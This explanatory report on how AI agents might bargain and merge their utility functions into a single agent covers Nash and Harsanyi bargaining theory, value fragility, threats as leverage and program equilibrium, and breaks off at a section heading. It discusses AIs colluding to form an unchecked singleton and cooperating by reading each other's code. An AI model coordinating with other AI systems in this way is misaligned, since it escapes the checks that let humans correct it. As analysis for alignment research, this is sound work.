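# Utility-function merger: how bargaining among AI agents could turn many optimizers into one

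## What it means to merge utility functions, and why it matters for AI risk

Utility-function merger is a proposed way for AI systems with different goals to cooperate. The systems agree on a combined goal and hand everything they control to a single agent that pursues it, instead of competing or trading one deal at a time. The proposal dates from online discussions of advanced AI in the 2000s and draws on bargaining theory, an older branch of economics. It matters for AI risk because many people hope that a world with several powerful AIs would be safer than a world with one, and merger could turn several into one without a war.

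### Fight, divide or merge

A standard illustration comes from the blogger Scott Alexander, in *The Hour I First Believed* (2018). Humans build an AI whose goal is to turn the universe into paperclips, and aliens in the Andromeda galaxy build one whose goal is to turn the universe into thumbtacks. The two AIs expand until they meet, and then they have three options.

The two AIs can fight, but either could lose everything, and even the winner will have spent resources on weapons instead of paperclips or thumbtacks. A costly victory might also leave the winner vulnerable to a third party, and a losing superintelligence might wreck the universe out of spite or as a strategy. If both can predict who would win, fighting is also rather pointless.

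The two AIs can divide the universe and each keep to its own part, or they can build one agent that pursues both their goals. In Alexander's version, the paperclip AI has a 60% chance of winning a war and both sides know it, so each rewrites itself into an agreed successor that values paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60-40 mix. Alexander calls this a "values handshake", and LessWrong, a forum where much of this literature first appeared, has a reference page under that name.

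To illustrate the benefit of the third option, suppose two galaxies are available. The first would yield 10 units of paperclips or 2 of thumbtacks, and the second 2 of paperclips or 10 of thumbtacks. A war would destroy a quarter of everything.

| | Paperclips | Thumbtacks |
|---|---|---|
| Fight (average over who wins) | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Each AI takes half of each galaxy | 6 | 6 |
| One agent serves both goals | 10 | 10 |

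The merged agent does better because it puts each galaxy to the use that suits it. Two separate AIs could get the same result by swapping their halves, but they would have to negotiate the swap, and each would have to make sure the other kept its word. Merging avoids this and also lets them deal with any third party as a single agent.

### The vocabulary

A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome, and an agent tries to maximize the expected value of that number, which is its average weighted by each outcome's probability. The paperclip AI's utility function is the number of paperclips. An *expected-utility maximizer* is an agent whose choices always maximize the expected value of its utility function.

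The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Being dry but encumbered has a utility of 5, being wet has a utility of 0, and being dry with free hands has a utility of 10. Taking the umbrella gives 5 whether or not it rains. Leaving it gives an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so an expected-utility maximizer takes the umbrella.

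Utility here is a measure of an agent's preferences. It need not be pleasure or money, and the agent does not pursue it as a separate goal. LessWrong's *utility function* warns against confusing utility functions with utilitarianism, which is a moral theory about everyone's welfare. An agent can have a utility function even if it is perfectly selfish or cares only about office supplies.

People often fail to choose this way. The reason to expect advanced AIs to choose this way is a family of mathematical results called the coherence theorems. According to these theorems, an agent whose behavior fits no utility function must be using a strategy that some other strategy beats. There is dispute over how much we can infer from these theorems about the AIs people will actually build, and much of the case for merger depends on the answer.

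In bargaining theory, the *disagreement point* is what each party gets if bargaining fails. For the two AIs, it is the war, which is worth 5.4 to one and 3.6 to the other. The disagreement point is milder in *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950), the founding paper of the field, where Bill and Jack have some goods to barter and each goes home with what he brought if they cannot agree. Bill's book is worth 2 to Bill and 4 to Jack. Jack's pen is worth 1 to Jack and 10 to Bill. If they swap the two, Bill gains 8 and Jack gains 3, so both are worse off without a deal.

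The *Pareto frontier* is the set of outcomes at which no party can gain unless another loses. Splitting each galaxy in half is not on it, since both AIs can do better. Making 10 units of each product is on it, because the only way to get 2 more units of paperclips is to convert the second galaxy to paperclips and lose all 10 units of thumbtacks.

In the standard proposal, the merged agent maximizes a *compromise objective*, a weighted sum of the parties' utility functions:

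$$W = w_1 U_1 + w_2 U_2$$

Here $U_1$ and $U_2$ are the two utility functions, and the *weights* $w_1$ and $w_2$ set how much each one counts. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018) justifies the sum by citing a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi. Under this theorem, if the parties agree on the probabilities, an agent that acts for all of them and stays on the Pareto frontier maximizes some fixed weighted sum of their utility functions.

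### Why "60-40" means nothing without a scale

The scale and zero point of a utility function are arbitrary. If $U$ describes an agent's preferences, so does $aU + b$ for any positive $a$ and any $b$. If we double all the walker's utilities and add 5, taking the umbrella scores 15 and leaving it scores 13, so the walker still takes it.

This freedom has limits. Changing the values from 5, 0 and 10 to 4, 2 and 8 keeps the three outcomes in the same order, but leaving the umbrella now wins by 4.4 to 4. The choice depends on the relative size of the gaps between outcomes, not just their order. For example, going from vanilla ice cream to chocolate might be worth 60% as much to someone as going from no ice cream to vanilla.

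The scale of a single agent's utility function doesn't affect its choices, but when two agents' utilities are added together, the choice of scale determines the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that we can't assume a utility of 10 for Alice equals a utility of 10 for Bob, any more than we can assume an A in differential equations equals an A in basket weaving.

Suppose that, in the galaxy example, paperclips have a weight of 0.6 and thumbtacks 0.4, and each unit of product is worth one point of utility. The second galaxy is then worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 as paperclips and 0.4 × 10 = 4 as thumbtacks, so the merged agent makes thumbtacks there. If the paperclip AI instead reports ten points per paperclip, its preferences are the same, and on its own it would behave exactly as before. But with the same 60-40 weights, the second galaxy now scores 12 as paperclips and 4 as thumbtacks,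 so the merged agent makes no thumbtacks at all.

The weights also don't fix shares of the output. With one point per unit, the 60-40 weights led to equal amounts of the two products. A weight works more like an exchange rate, setting how many thumbtacks the merged agent will give up for a paperclip. An agreement between two AIs to merge "60-40" therefore has no definite meaning until they also agree on units. Nash removes half the freedom in choosing each party's utility scale by setting its utility to zero at the disagreement point, but the size of its unit remains open, and the parties have good reason to argue about it.

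### Value fragility

No human would be happy with a universe of paperclips and thumbtacks in any ratio. The harder case is an AI, or a merged agent, whose goals nearly match human values. One might expect it to produce a future nearly as good as an agent with exactly human values would.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by a goal system that inherits human morals in reliable detail. He supports this by imagining minds that each lack one part of human value. A mind with nearly all of human value but no boredom may replay one optimized experience until the end of time. A mind that wants the feelings people enjoy, but does not care whether they correspond to anything, will feel that it has made a discovery or helped a friend while doing neither.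 A mind that cares about everything except conscious experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky is unsure whether this last case is possible.

Yudkowsky writes, "A single blow and all value shatters," but adds that only some blows would do this. He also responds to the objection that any sufficiently intelligent mind would get bored. He argues that human boredom is a particular product of evolution, and that most possible expected-utility maximizers would explore for as long as it was useful, then repeat the best thing they had found.

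The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *An even deeper atheism* (2024), draws the broader lesson that extreme optimization for a slightly wrong utility function tends to lead to worthless outcomes. For any two value holders, *value fragility* is the claim that a future optimized intensely for one's slightly different values is worth little by the other's. This claim goes well beyond the original examples. Carlsmith cites an objection from the AI researcher Katja Grace that those examples are all quite specific ways of being "slightly different". Each deletes a whole dimension of value, and it does not follow that a small error in every dimension would be as bad.

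The nearest thing to a general argument that Carlsmith finds is "extremal Goodhart", a variant of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once people optimize for it. It runs as follows:

1. Over the range of familiar situations, the true utility function and the slightly wrong one are correlated, so what scores well on one mostly scores well on the other.
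2. A powerful optimizer searches a far larger space of possible outcomes.
3. Somewhere in that larger space the correlation breaks down, and learning that an outcome is the very best by the wrong function tells you nothing about its true value.
4. You should then expect the optimizer's favorite outcome to be about as good as a random one, and a random arrangement of matter is worth roughly nothing.

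Carlsmith does not think this argument is airtight. The third step is the weak one, because it needs an account of when and why the correlation fails, and for which kinds of error. Carlsmith quotes an analogy of Alexander's that illustrates this step. Several rail lines in the San Francisco area share the same track between Balboa Park and West Oakland, so it does not matter which train you take over that stretch, but one line ends in Richmond and another in Warm Springs.

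The argument also applies to people. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians want as little suffering as possible. In daily life they agree about nearly everything. But if each could optimize the universe, the classical utilitarian would fill it with happiness, while the negative utilitarian would be content with an empty one.

Value fragility is independent of the claim that people who reflect carefully on their values will end up further apart. Two people might start with different moral intuitions and reason their way to identical values, in which case they would have no conflict even if value is fragile. Or they might always disagree about what an ideal world contains but still find each other's ideal worlds very good, so that neither loses much. The problem arises when both claims hold. Carlsmith calls human convergence a strong and convenient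 hypothesis that nobody has yet defended, but also expects that a great many humans, if given control of the universe, would do far better than filling it with paperclips.

### Many value holders, or one

If value is fragile, a single agent with unchecked power is dangerous, which suggests preventing any one agent from having such power. Carlsmith observes that human societies never depended on everyone sharing the same utility function. People live with others whose ideal universe they might hate, and checks and balances mostly stop those others from bringing it about. On this view, alignment is partly a problem about the balance of power, and a *multipolar* world, in which several agents with different values hold power, might limit the damage from a mistake in any one agent's values. This report calls this supposed tendency *error-blunting*.

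In *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (December 2025), Millidge sorts visions of the future into "AI monotheism" and "AI polytheism" and asks how human values might survive among many competing AIs. One commenter on Carlsmith's essay finds a reason for optimism in human population growth, which constantly adds people who do not share your exact values and shrinks your share of power. The commenter argues that few of us would nonetheless be better off on an Earth with 800 million people instead of 8 billion.

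Carlsmith is warier, because a world divided between staple maximizers and thumbtack maximizers has no dictator but still ends up full of staples and thumbtacks. Agents with good values also need enough power to protect those values.

Merger is another threat to that hope. In *trade or merge?*, a message to an AI mailing list, Dai (2008) suggested that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a "singleton", a single agent in control of everything, because that is the most efficient way to cooperate. Each AI would agree to merge because it expects to do better by its own values, but afterward no rivals would be left to check what the merged agent does.

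Merging may or may not preserve error-blunting. The merged utility function is a weighted sum of the parties' own, so if no party values novelty, the merged agent won't either. If even one party does, the merged objective will include novelty, though the other parties would have left it out. How much this matters depends on the weights and on whether the merged agent can satisfy that party without giving up much of what the others want.

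The first question is whether agents with different goals would merge, given that they would have to agree on weights and verify what they were building. The second is whether the merged agent would keep the protection that many separate value holders are thought to give, or would be another single optimizer whose small errors could be ruinous.

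## 1950 to 1975: why a bargain produces a weighted sum, and what sets the weights

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that explains why a merged agent would maximize a weighted sum of the original agents' utility functions. Nash's bargaining solution of 1950 is the best-known account of how two parties would settle on the weights. The mathematics of Harsanyi's theorem is settled, but there are several rival rules for setting the weights, and none has won general acceptance.

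### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, was writing about ethics, and wanted to know how a society should rank outcomes given the way its members rank them. The theorem has four assumptions:

1. Each member maximizes expected utility.
2. The group, acting as a single chooser, also maximizes expected utility.
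3. Everyone uses the same probabilities.
4. If every member prefers one option to another, so does the group, and if every member is indifferent, so is the group.

It follows that the group's utility function has the form

$$W = w_1 U_1 + w_2 U_2 + \dots + w_n U_n + b$$

where none of the weights is negative and the constant $b$ makes no difference to any choice.

The proof is short for two AIs, Red and Blue. Suppose Red gets the same expected utility from two options, and so does Blue. Both AIs are indifferent between the options, so the group must be too. The group's utility therefore depends only on Red's and Blue's expected utilities, $(u_1, u_2)$.

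If a fair coin decides between any two options, Red's expected utility is the average of its utilities for those options, and Blue's is calculated the same way. The group also maximizes expected utility, so its value for the coin toss is the average of its values for the two options. Other odds give weighted averages. The only functions of $u_1$ and $u_2$ that preserve these averages are a constant plus a fixed multiple of $u_1$ plus a fixed multiple of $u_2$. The unanimity assumption rules out negative multiples.

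Suppose the merged agent ranks outcomes by how well the worse-off AI does, instead of by a weighted sum. It can give Red and Blue utilities of (2, 0), (0, 2) or (0.9, 0.9). A coin toss between (2, 0) and (0, 2) gives each AI an expected utility of 1, so both prefer the toss to a certain 0.9. But one of them always ends up with 0 after the toss, so the merged agent values the toss at 0 and picks (0.9, 0.9), against the preferences of both AIs.

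One can still reject the theorem's assumptions. Since 2022, critics have argued that a group may have good reason not to maximize expected utility, and work from 2017 deals with parties who disagree about the probabilities.

*Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* separates this theorem from two others in Harsanyi's case for utilitarianism. In one of them, from 1953, Harsanyi argued for counting everyone equally by imagining an impartial observer who does not know which member of society they will be. This argument has little force for an AI that knows which party it is, so it gives Red and Blue little reason to choose equal weights.

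### Sen's objection

The economist Amartya Sen objected that Harsanyi's theorem concerns preferences, not welfare, because its utility functions describe how people choose among gambles. Suppose a woman's utility is the square root of the money she has, so she takes a sure $25 over a 50% chance of $81, since 5 is more than 4.5. She might choose this way because each extra dollar brings her less happiness than the one before, or because every dollar brings her the same happiness but she dislikes risk. Her utility function is the same in both cases, even though her welfare differs. If Sen is right, Harsanyi showed that the group's choices fit a sum of these functions, but not that the overall good is a sum of people's well-being.

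Sen's objection matters less for a bargain, because each party accepts or rejects a merger according to its own preferences among gambles, which its utility function describes, rather than according to the overall good. The theorem would apply even to a paperclip AI that had no welfare at all. The objection matters again if someone argues that a merger would be good *because* the merged agent maximizes a sum of utilities.

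Sen also complained about the weights. Harsanyi's theorem takes one set of preferences at a time, and nothing in it keeps the weights the same when preferences change. This is a gap in a theory of ethics, but Red and Blue have to negotiate their weights anyway.

### The shape of the frontier

The same conclusion has a geometric version. On a graph with Red's expected utility on the horizontal axis and Blue's on the vertical axis, each thing the two could do together is a point. These points form a convex region, which means it has no dents. Narahari (2012), in *The Two Person Bargaining Problem*, gives the standard reason that the parties can agree to pick at random between any two available points, and by varying the odds they can reach every point on the line between them.

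For given weights, all the points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line with slope $-w_1/w_2$. Maximizing the sum means moving this line outward as far as possible while it still touches the region. Because the region has no dents, every point on the Pareto frontier has a straight line through it with the whole region on one side, and the slope of that line gives the weights. Any deal that wastes nothing therefore maximizes some weighted sum, even if the parties never thought about weights.

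The argument works only if the AIs can randomize between outcomes. Suppose the only outcomes are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). No weighted sum is highest at (4, 4), because when the weights add up to 1, (4, 4) scores 4 and one of the extreme outcomes scores at least 5. Without randomizing, (4, 4) would still be on the frontier, since neither extreme is better for both AIs. But a coin toss between the extremes gives an expected (5, 5), which both AIs prefer, so randomizing removes (4, 4) from the frontier.

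At the ends of the frontier, the line that fits may give one AI a weight of zero. A merged agent that gives Blue zero weight might choose, among outcomes equally good for Red, one that hurts Blue needlessly. In *Characterizing Pareto Optima*, Che, Kim and colleagues (2020) handle this by maximizing one weighted sum, then using another to break any ties, and so on. They proved that an outcome is Pareto optimal exactly when it can be reached by some finite sequence of these steps in which the weights are eventually all positive.

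The shape of the frontier determines how much the weights matter. In the two-galaxy example, the frontier has a corner at 10 units of paperclips and 10 of thumbtacks. With one point per unit, any paperclip weight between about 0.17 and 0.83 gives that corner the highest weighted sum, which is why the 60-40 agent made equal amounts of both.

On a smoothly curved frontier, each change in the weights moves the outcome a little. On a flat one, the weights do almost nothing until they suddenly do everything. As an illustration, suppose Red and Blue have 100 units of a resource to divide:

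| Weights (Red, Blue) | Split if utility is the square root of one's share | Split if utility equals one's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.50 | 50/50 | every split ties |
| 0.51, 0.49 | 52/48 | 100/0 |
| 0.60, 0.40 | 69/31 | 100/0 |
| 0.90, 0.10 | 99/1 | 100/0 |

When utility is the square root of an AI's share, each AI cares less about an extra unit the more it already has, so the merged agent has a reason to give both AIs something. If utility instead equals the share, a merged agent with 60-40 weights gives Blue nothing, and no weights make a 60/40 split the only best choice.

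This is awkward for the paperclip and thumbtack AIs, whose utility is just the number of paperclips or thumbtacks made. Wherever the same matter would make either product equally well, the frontier between them is flat. If they want a 60/40 division, they must write it into the agreement as a tie-breaking rule, or agree to a lottery in which the paperclip AI has a 60% chance of getting everything.

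### Nash's solution and the weights it implies

Nash wanted to find the one point on the frontier that two rational bargainers would choose. He assumed that they are equally skilled at bargaining and know each other's preferences fully. He then looked for a rule that meets certain conditions, or *axioms*, which later writers usually list as follows:

- **Efficiency.** The deal is on the Pareto frontier.
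- **Scale invariance.** Multiplying one party's utilities by a positive number does not change the deal.
- **Symmetry.** If swapping the two parties leaves the graph unchanged, both gain equally.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** If some options disappear that the parties would not have chosen anyway, the deal stays the same.

Only one rule satisfies all four. Write $d_1$ and $d_2$ for what the parties get at the disagreement point. They should choose the outcome that maximizes the product of their gains:

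$$(u_1 - d_1)(u_2 - d_2)$$

Nash's proof also tells us the weights:

1. Set both utilities to zero at the disagreement point. Call the gains at the product-maximizing outcome $g_1$ and $g_2$, and rescale each party's utility so that this gain counts as 1. The outcome is now at (1, 1).
2. No available outcome has rescaled utilities that add up to more than 2. If one did, a small step from (1, 1) toward it would raise the product above 1.
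3. All the options therefore lie on or below the line $u_1 + u_2 = 2$. Draw a larger symmetric region that contains them all and has this line as its edge. If the parties could choose anything in the larger region, efficiency and symmetry would require them to choose (1, 1).
4. Now take away the extra options. The outcome (1, 1) is still available, so by the independence axiom it is still the deal.

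In the rescaled units, the line in step 3 gives both parties equal weight. To return to the original units, divide each party's utility by its gain. The compromise objective is

$$W = \frac{U_1}{g_1} + \frac{U_2}{g_2}$$

and each party's weight is proportional to 1 divided by its gain.

The party that gains more gets a smaller weight partly because the weight converts between units. If the paperclip AI reports ten points per paperclip instead of one, its measured gain is ten times as large, its weight relative to the thumbtack AI's falls to a tenth, and the merged agent behaves exactly as it would have before. Rescaling, which eliminated thumbtacks in the earlier example, therefore no longer changes the outcome.

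We can check the formula on the barter between Bill and Jack. In Nash's full example, Bill owns five things and Jack owns four:

| Item | Owner | Worth to Bill | Worth to Jack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book | Bill | 2 | 4 |
| Whip | Bill | 2 | 2 |
| Ball | Bill | 2 | 1 |
| Bat | Bill | 2 | 2 |
| Box | Bill | 4 | 1 |
| Pen | Jack | 10 | 1 |
| Toy | Jack | 4 | 1 |
| Knife | Jack | 6 | 2 |
| Hat | Jack | 2 | 2 |

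In Nash's solution, Bill hands over everything except the box, and Jack hands over everything except the hat. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, so the weights are 5/17 for Bill and 12/17 for Jack. A single agent that uses those weights, and assigns each item to whoever yields the higher weighted utility, reproduces Nash's deal item by item. The ball is worth 10/17 with Bill and 12/17 with Jack, so it goes to Jack. The box is worth 20/17 with Bill and 12/17 with Jack, so it stays with Bill. With equal weights, the ball would have stayed with Bill too.

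We can do the same calculation for the two galaxies, where war was worth 5.4 to the paperclip AI and 3.6 to the thumbtack AI. Nash's rule selects 10 units of each product. The gains are 4.6 and 6.4, so the weights are about 0.58 and 0.42. These weights are close to the 60-40 mix in Alexander's story, but only because we happened to count one point per unit. In Nash's theory, the odds of winning a war affect the weights indirectly, by changing what each side gets if talks fail.

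### An illustration with 100 units

Red and Blue again have 100 units to divide, and each agent's utility is the square root of its share. If both get nothing when talks fail, the disagreement point is (0, 0). The problem is then symmetric, so they split the units 50/50 and their utilities get equal weights.

Suppose instead that the disagreement payoffs are (5, 1). Without a deal, Red ends up with 25 units and Blue with 1, and the conflict destroys the rest. If $x$ is Red's share, Nash's rule maximizes

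$$(\sqrt{x} - 5)(\sqrt{100 - x} - 1)$$

The best $x$ is about 68, which leaves 32 for Blue. Red's utility rises from 5 to 8.23, a gain of 3.23, and Blue's rises from 1 to 5.68, a gain of 4.68. Their weights are proportional to 1/3.23 and 1/4.68, or about 0.59 and 0.41 when scaled to add up to 1. Red gets the larger share because it gains less from the deal than Blue and needs it less.

If Red is also the better negotiator, the symmetry axiom fails. The economist Ehud Kalai showed in 1977 that without this axiom, the way two parties would divide a dollar determines how they settle every other bargain. But the theory does not explain why they would divide the dollar, say, 70/30 instead of 60/40.

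### Kalai and Smorodinsky

Most criticism of Nash's rule targets the independence axiom. In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) replaced it with the requirement that Blue must not end up worse off when new options let Blue do better at every level of Red's utility and leave Red's best possible outcome unchanged. They showed that the resulting four axioms also lead to a unique solution, different from Nash's.

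Under their rule, each party gets the same fraction of its maximum possible gain. With disagreement payoffs of (5, 1), Red could gain at most 4.95, by leaving Blue with a single unit, and Blue could gain at most 7.66, by leaving Red with 25 units. Each can get about 63% of its maximum gain, which gives a 66/34 split and weights of about 0.58 and 0.42. The choice of rule makes little difference in this example.

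In other cases it matters a lot. In *A Perspective-Invariant Approach to Nash Bargaining*, Nalebuff imagines Abe and Bea dividing a serving of broccoli. Bea wants all of it, but Abe is full after two-thirds. Each one's utility rises steadily from 0 with no broccoli to 1 when fully satisfied, and neither gets any without a deal.

| Rule | Abe's share | Bea's share |
|---|---|---|
| Maximize the sum of the two utilities | 2/3 | 1/3 |
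| Nash | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Kalai and Smorodinsky | 2/5 | 3/5 |
| Nash's axioms applied to sacrifices | 1/3 | 2/3 |

If Abe had wanted the whole serving, the problem would have been symmetric and both rules would have given half to each. Abe's smaller appetite removes the options in which Abe benefits from more than two-thirds of the serving, but the two would not have chosen those anyway, so Nash's rule still gives half to each. Under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, Abe's share falls because the most Abe could gain is now smaller. Nakamura (2025), in *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives and generalized Nash bargaining solutions*, states the long-running complaint that the independence axiom requires the same choice even when the loss of options has changed the balance of bargaining power. Nakamura weakens the axiom and obtains a family of rules, with Nash's at one extreme and Kalai and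 Smorodinsky's at the other.

The last row of the table is based on how much each has to give up from the outcome in which both get everything they want. Nalebuff applies Nash's own axioms to these sacrifices and gets a division that leaves Abe with a third of the broccoli instead of half.

All four divisions lie on one straight segment of the frontier, so they all maximize the same weighted sum, with 0.4 on Abe's utility and 0.6 on Bea's. That segment extends to the division in which Bea gets everything, so Abe and Bea could agree on the weights and still disagree about who gets two-thirds of the broccoli.

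### Why threats pay

Nash's 1950 paper leaves out threats because it assumes that neither party can affect the other without the other's consent. This assumption is a poor fit for two AIs that might go to war. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the theory to include threats. Each party first commits to what it will do if talks fail. These commitments set the disagreement point from which the parties then bargain.

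A threat can increase a bargainer's share. Suppose that Red and Blue would each have 25 units if talks failed. The disagreement payoffs are then (5, 5), and Red and Blue split the 100 units evenly. Now Red acquires a weapon that would destroy 24 of Blue's 25 units. The disagreement payoffs become (5, 1), and Red's share rises from 50 to 68, though Red never fires the weapon. Even if using it would also destroy 9 of Red's own units, making the payoffs (4, 1), Red would still get 63.

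The arithmetic is simplest when the parties can pay each other and measure utility in money. If $T$ is the most they can make together, Nash's rule gives Red

$$\tfrac{1}{2}T + \tfrac{1}{2}(d_1 - d_2)$$

Red gains 50 cents for each extra dollar of damage it can threaten to do to Blue, and loses 50 cents for each dollar the threat would cost Red to carry out. So Red chooses the threat that maximizes its own payoff minus Blue's. Both sides have a reason to spend resources on ways to hurt each other, and if they then merge, the weights reflect the result of this arms race.

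All of this assumes that Red would carry out the threat, even though it may be better off backing down once talks have failed. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, note that enforcing threats is a problem in Nash's one-shot setting. They reach an analogous solution in an infinitely repeated game where the parties can sign contracts and enforcement is much less of a problem. Houba and Bolt (1997), in *Strategic bargaining in the variable threat game*, had the parties take turns making offers, with some risk that talks would break down. Their results differed from the standard ones, both with and without commitment, and they had to add assumptions to recover the standard results. Nash's account of threats is therefore less robust than his product rule.

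It isn't obvious which disagreement point to use. Narahari lists three candidates: the payoff each party can guarantee itself against an opponent trying to minimize that payoff, an equilibrium the parties would naturally reach without a deal, and the outcome of Nash's threat game. Each can lead to different weights.

### Rules that reward threats less

A 2022 LessWrong series, which includes *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, criticizes bargaining rules that let a party gain by inventing worse ways to hurt others. The series ends with an alternative, the ROSE value ("random-order surplus extraction").

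Suppose that only Red can act and that Blue can only pay Red. Red has three options, with payoffs in dollars:

| Red's action | Red | Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Red's favorite | 41 | 0 |
| Best for the two combined | 30 | 40 |
| Attack Blue | 35 | −60 |

Under the formula for threats, Red threatens to attack, because 35 − (−60) = 95 is the largest difference available. The two then agree on the action that makes $70 in total, and Blue pays Red until Red has $82.50 and Blue has lost $12.50. Blue would have been better off if Red had ignored Blue and taken Red's favorite action.

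Under ROSE, Blue pays Red just enough to make Red as well off with the best overall action as with Red's own favorite. Red ends up with $41 and Blue with $29. The outcome would be the same if the attack were not an option.

When both agents can act, the ROSE value is the average of the results from two hypothetical cases, one with each agent moving first. In each case, the first mover faces an opponent who will do what is best for itself, so the first mover gives the opponent the minimum needed to go along with its plan. The opponent then proposes whatever is best for the two of them combined, guarantees the first mover what it would have got under its own plan, and keeps the rest.

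One can also apply ROSE to the 100 units. Each party's claim then depends on the most it could get while leaving the other at least its disagreement payoff, which is what the other gets if talks fail. In the table below, Red's disagreement payoff is always 5, while Red threatens Blue with worse and worse outcomes. A payoff of −20 is far worse for Blue than having nothing.

| Disagreement payoffs | Nash | ROSE |
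|---|---|---|
| (5, 5) | 50/50 | 50/50 |
| (5, 1) | 68/32 | 63/37 |
| (5, −20) | 96/4 | 64/36 |

Threats still help Red under ROSE, but only until Blue's position without a deal is as bad as having nothing. Under Nash's rule, making that position even worse keeps raising Red's share toward 100.

ROSE also does not fully neutralize conditional threats, in which Red arranges for every response except surrender to go badly for Blue, although it does neutralize a weapon that does the same damage whatever Blue does. Red's gain from a conditional threat depends on what Red wanted from Blue, not on how much Red could hurt Blue. Another weakness is that some bargaining problems have several ROSE points. One suggestion is to bargain again over which point to use, but this leaves the parties with a smaller version of the original problem.

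### Bargaining over the rule

Nalebuff once faced this problem when his company was negotiating with one 2,000 times its size. By working together, they could save $5 million, and the larger company wanted 80% of the savings. It argued that each dollar mattered much less to it, so it needed more dollars to benefit equally. Nalebuff's side replied that if money mattered so little to the larger company, it could easily give up 80%. Each side chose the principle that favored it, and Nalebuff sees no theoretical reason to prefer either principle.

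Experiments have not settled the matter. Nalebuff cites a 1974 experiment in which people dividing tokens of unequal value came closer to equal sacrifices than to equal gains. In data from a 1979 experiment, eight of nine negotiations ended at or near equal gains.

Nalebuff looked for rules that give the same answer whether one measures gains or sacrifices, and found a range of them. The range runs from Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule to *relative utilitarianism*, which puts each party's utility on a scale from 0 to 1 and maximizes the sum. For the broccoli, these rules give Abe from two-fifths to two-thirds.

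A separate argument for maximizing a sum applies when the parties do not yet know what they will bargain over. *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution* cites a 1981 result by the economist Roger Myerson that maximizing the plain sum of utilities is the only rule with a property called time independence when the parties face a lottery over future bargains. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two prizes Red and Blue will find. One is worth 30 to Red or 10 to Blue, the other 10 to Red or 30 to Blue, and they can divide either one. If they wait until they find the prize and then use Nash's rule, they split it in half, and each gets 10 on average. If they agree beforehand to maximize the sum, the prize goes to whoever values it more, and each party gets 15 on average.

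This is a good reason to agree early and then stick to fixed weights, but a weaker reason to make the weights equal. Red and Blue would also get 15 each if they applied Nash's rule to the whole plan before the coin toss. If Red had the better weapons, Nash's rule would give Red more, and Red would have no reason to prefer the plain sum.

Red and Blue could try to agree on a rule for choosing among rules. Nalebuff mentions a 1986 paper by the economist Eric van Damme, in which a procedure for resolving disputes over which rule to use leads back to Nash's. But a party that does badly under Nash's rule has no reason to accept that procedure.

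Agents with different ideas of fairness can still reach most deals. Suppose an agent thinks 50/50 is fair, but the proposer offers it 40 out of 100 and keeps 60. Yudkowsky proposed that the agent accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer then expects slightly less than the 50 it would have gotten from a 50/50 offer, so it gains nothing by asking for more. But both agents lose the deal about one time in six, even if the proposer honestly believes that 60/40 is fair.

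## From 2004: programs that check each other before cooperating

Nash's rule and the alternatives to it select a deal, but they don't make Red and Blue keep it. People rely on courts and police to enforce agreements, and two AIs that together control everything would have neither. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) described another way to make an agreement hold, by letting each party's program read the other's before it acts. Later work showed that this can work even if the two programs differ, and since 2025 researchers have tried the idea on language models.

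### Why the bargain unravels

Suppose Red and Blue agree to destroy their weapons before they merge. Each can keep the agreement or secretly hold some weapons back. In the table, Red's payoff comes first:

| | Blue disarms | Blue cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Red disarms | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Red cheats | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Blue disarms, Red gets 5 by cheating and 3 by disarming. If Blue cheats, Red gets 1 by cheating and 0 by disarming. Red does better by cheating either way, and so does Blue. So they both cheat and get 1 each, though both would have preferred 3. Exchanging promises doesn't help, because a promise doesn't change the payoffs.

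This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, game theory's standard model of failed cooperation. Its two actions are called *cooperate* and *defect*. Parties that meet many times can punish a cheat in the next round. But an AI can hand over everything it controls only once, and afterward it has no means of punishing a cheat.

### Cooperating with an exact copy

In Tennenholtz's version of the game, each player submits a program instead of choosing an action, and a computer runs both programs. A program is a set of instructions, but it is also a text file, so each program can read the other. Both players can submit this one:

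> If the other program's text is the same as mine, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.

The texts then match, both programs cooperate, and each player gets 3. If Blue switches to any other program, the texts differ, Red's program defects, and Blue gets at most 1. So Blue can't gain by switching, and neither can Red. Tennenholtz calls this a *program equilibrium*, a set of programs in which no player can do better by replacing their own while the others stay the same.

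The same method works in other games and with more players. Everyone submits the same program, which lists what each player should do if all the texts match and how to punish anyone whose text differs. Tennenholtz proved that such programs can support any result the players could reach by their own choices, as long as each player gets at least what it could guarantee itself if the others tried to minimize its payoff.

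This makes nearly any deal enforceable, so it doesn't help in choosing one. If Red and Blue have 100 units to divide and neither can secure anything alone, a 50/50 split and a 90/10 split are both program equilibria. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, because if both programs always defect, neither player gains by switching to a different program.

The exact-copy program, now nicknamed CliqueBot, is also very fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of two copies that defect against each other even though they differ only in a comment, a note for human readers that doesn't affect what the program does. AIs from different builders would be very unlikely to have matching code unless they had agreed on it beforehand.

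### Cooperating when there is a proof

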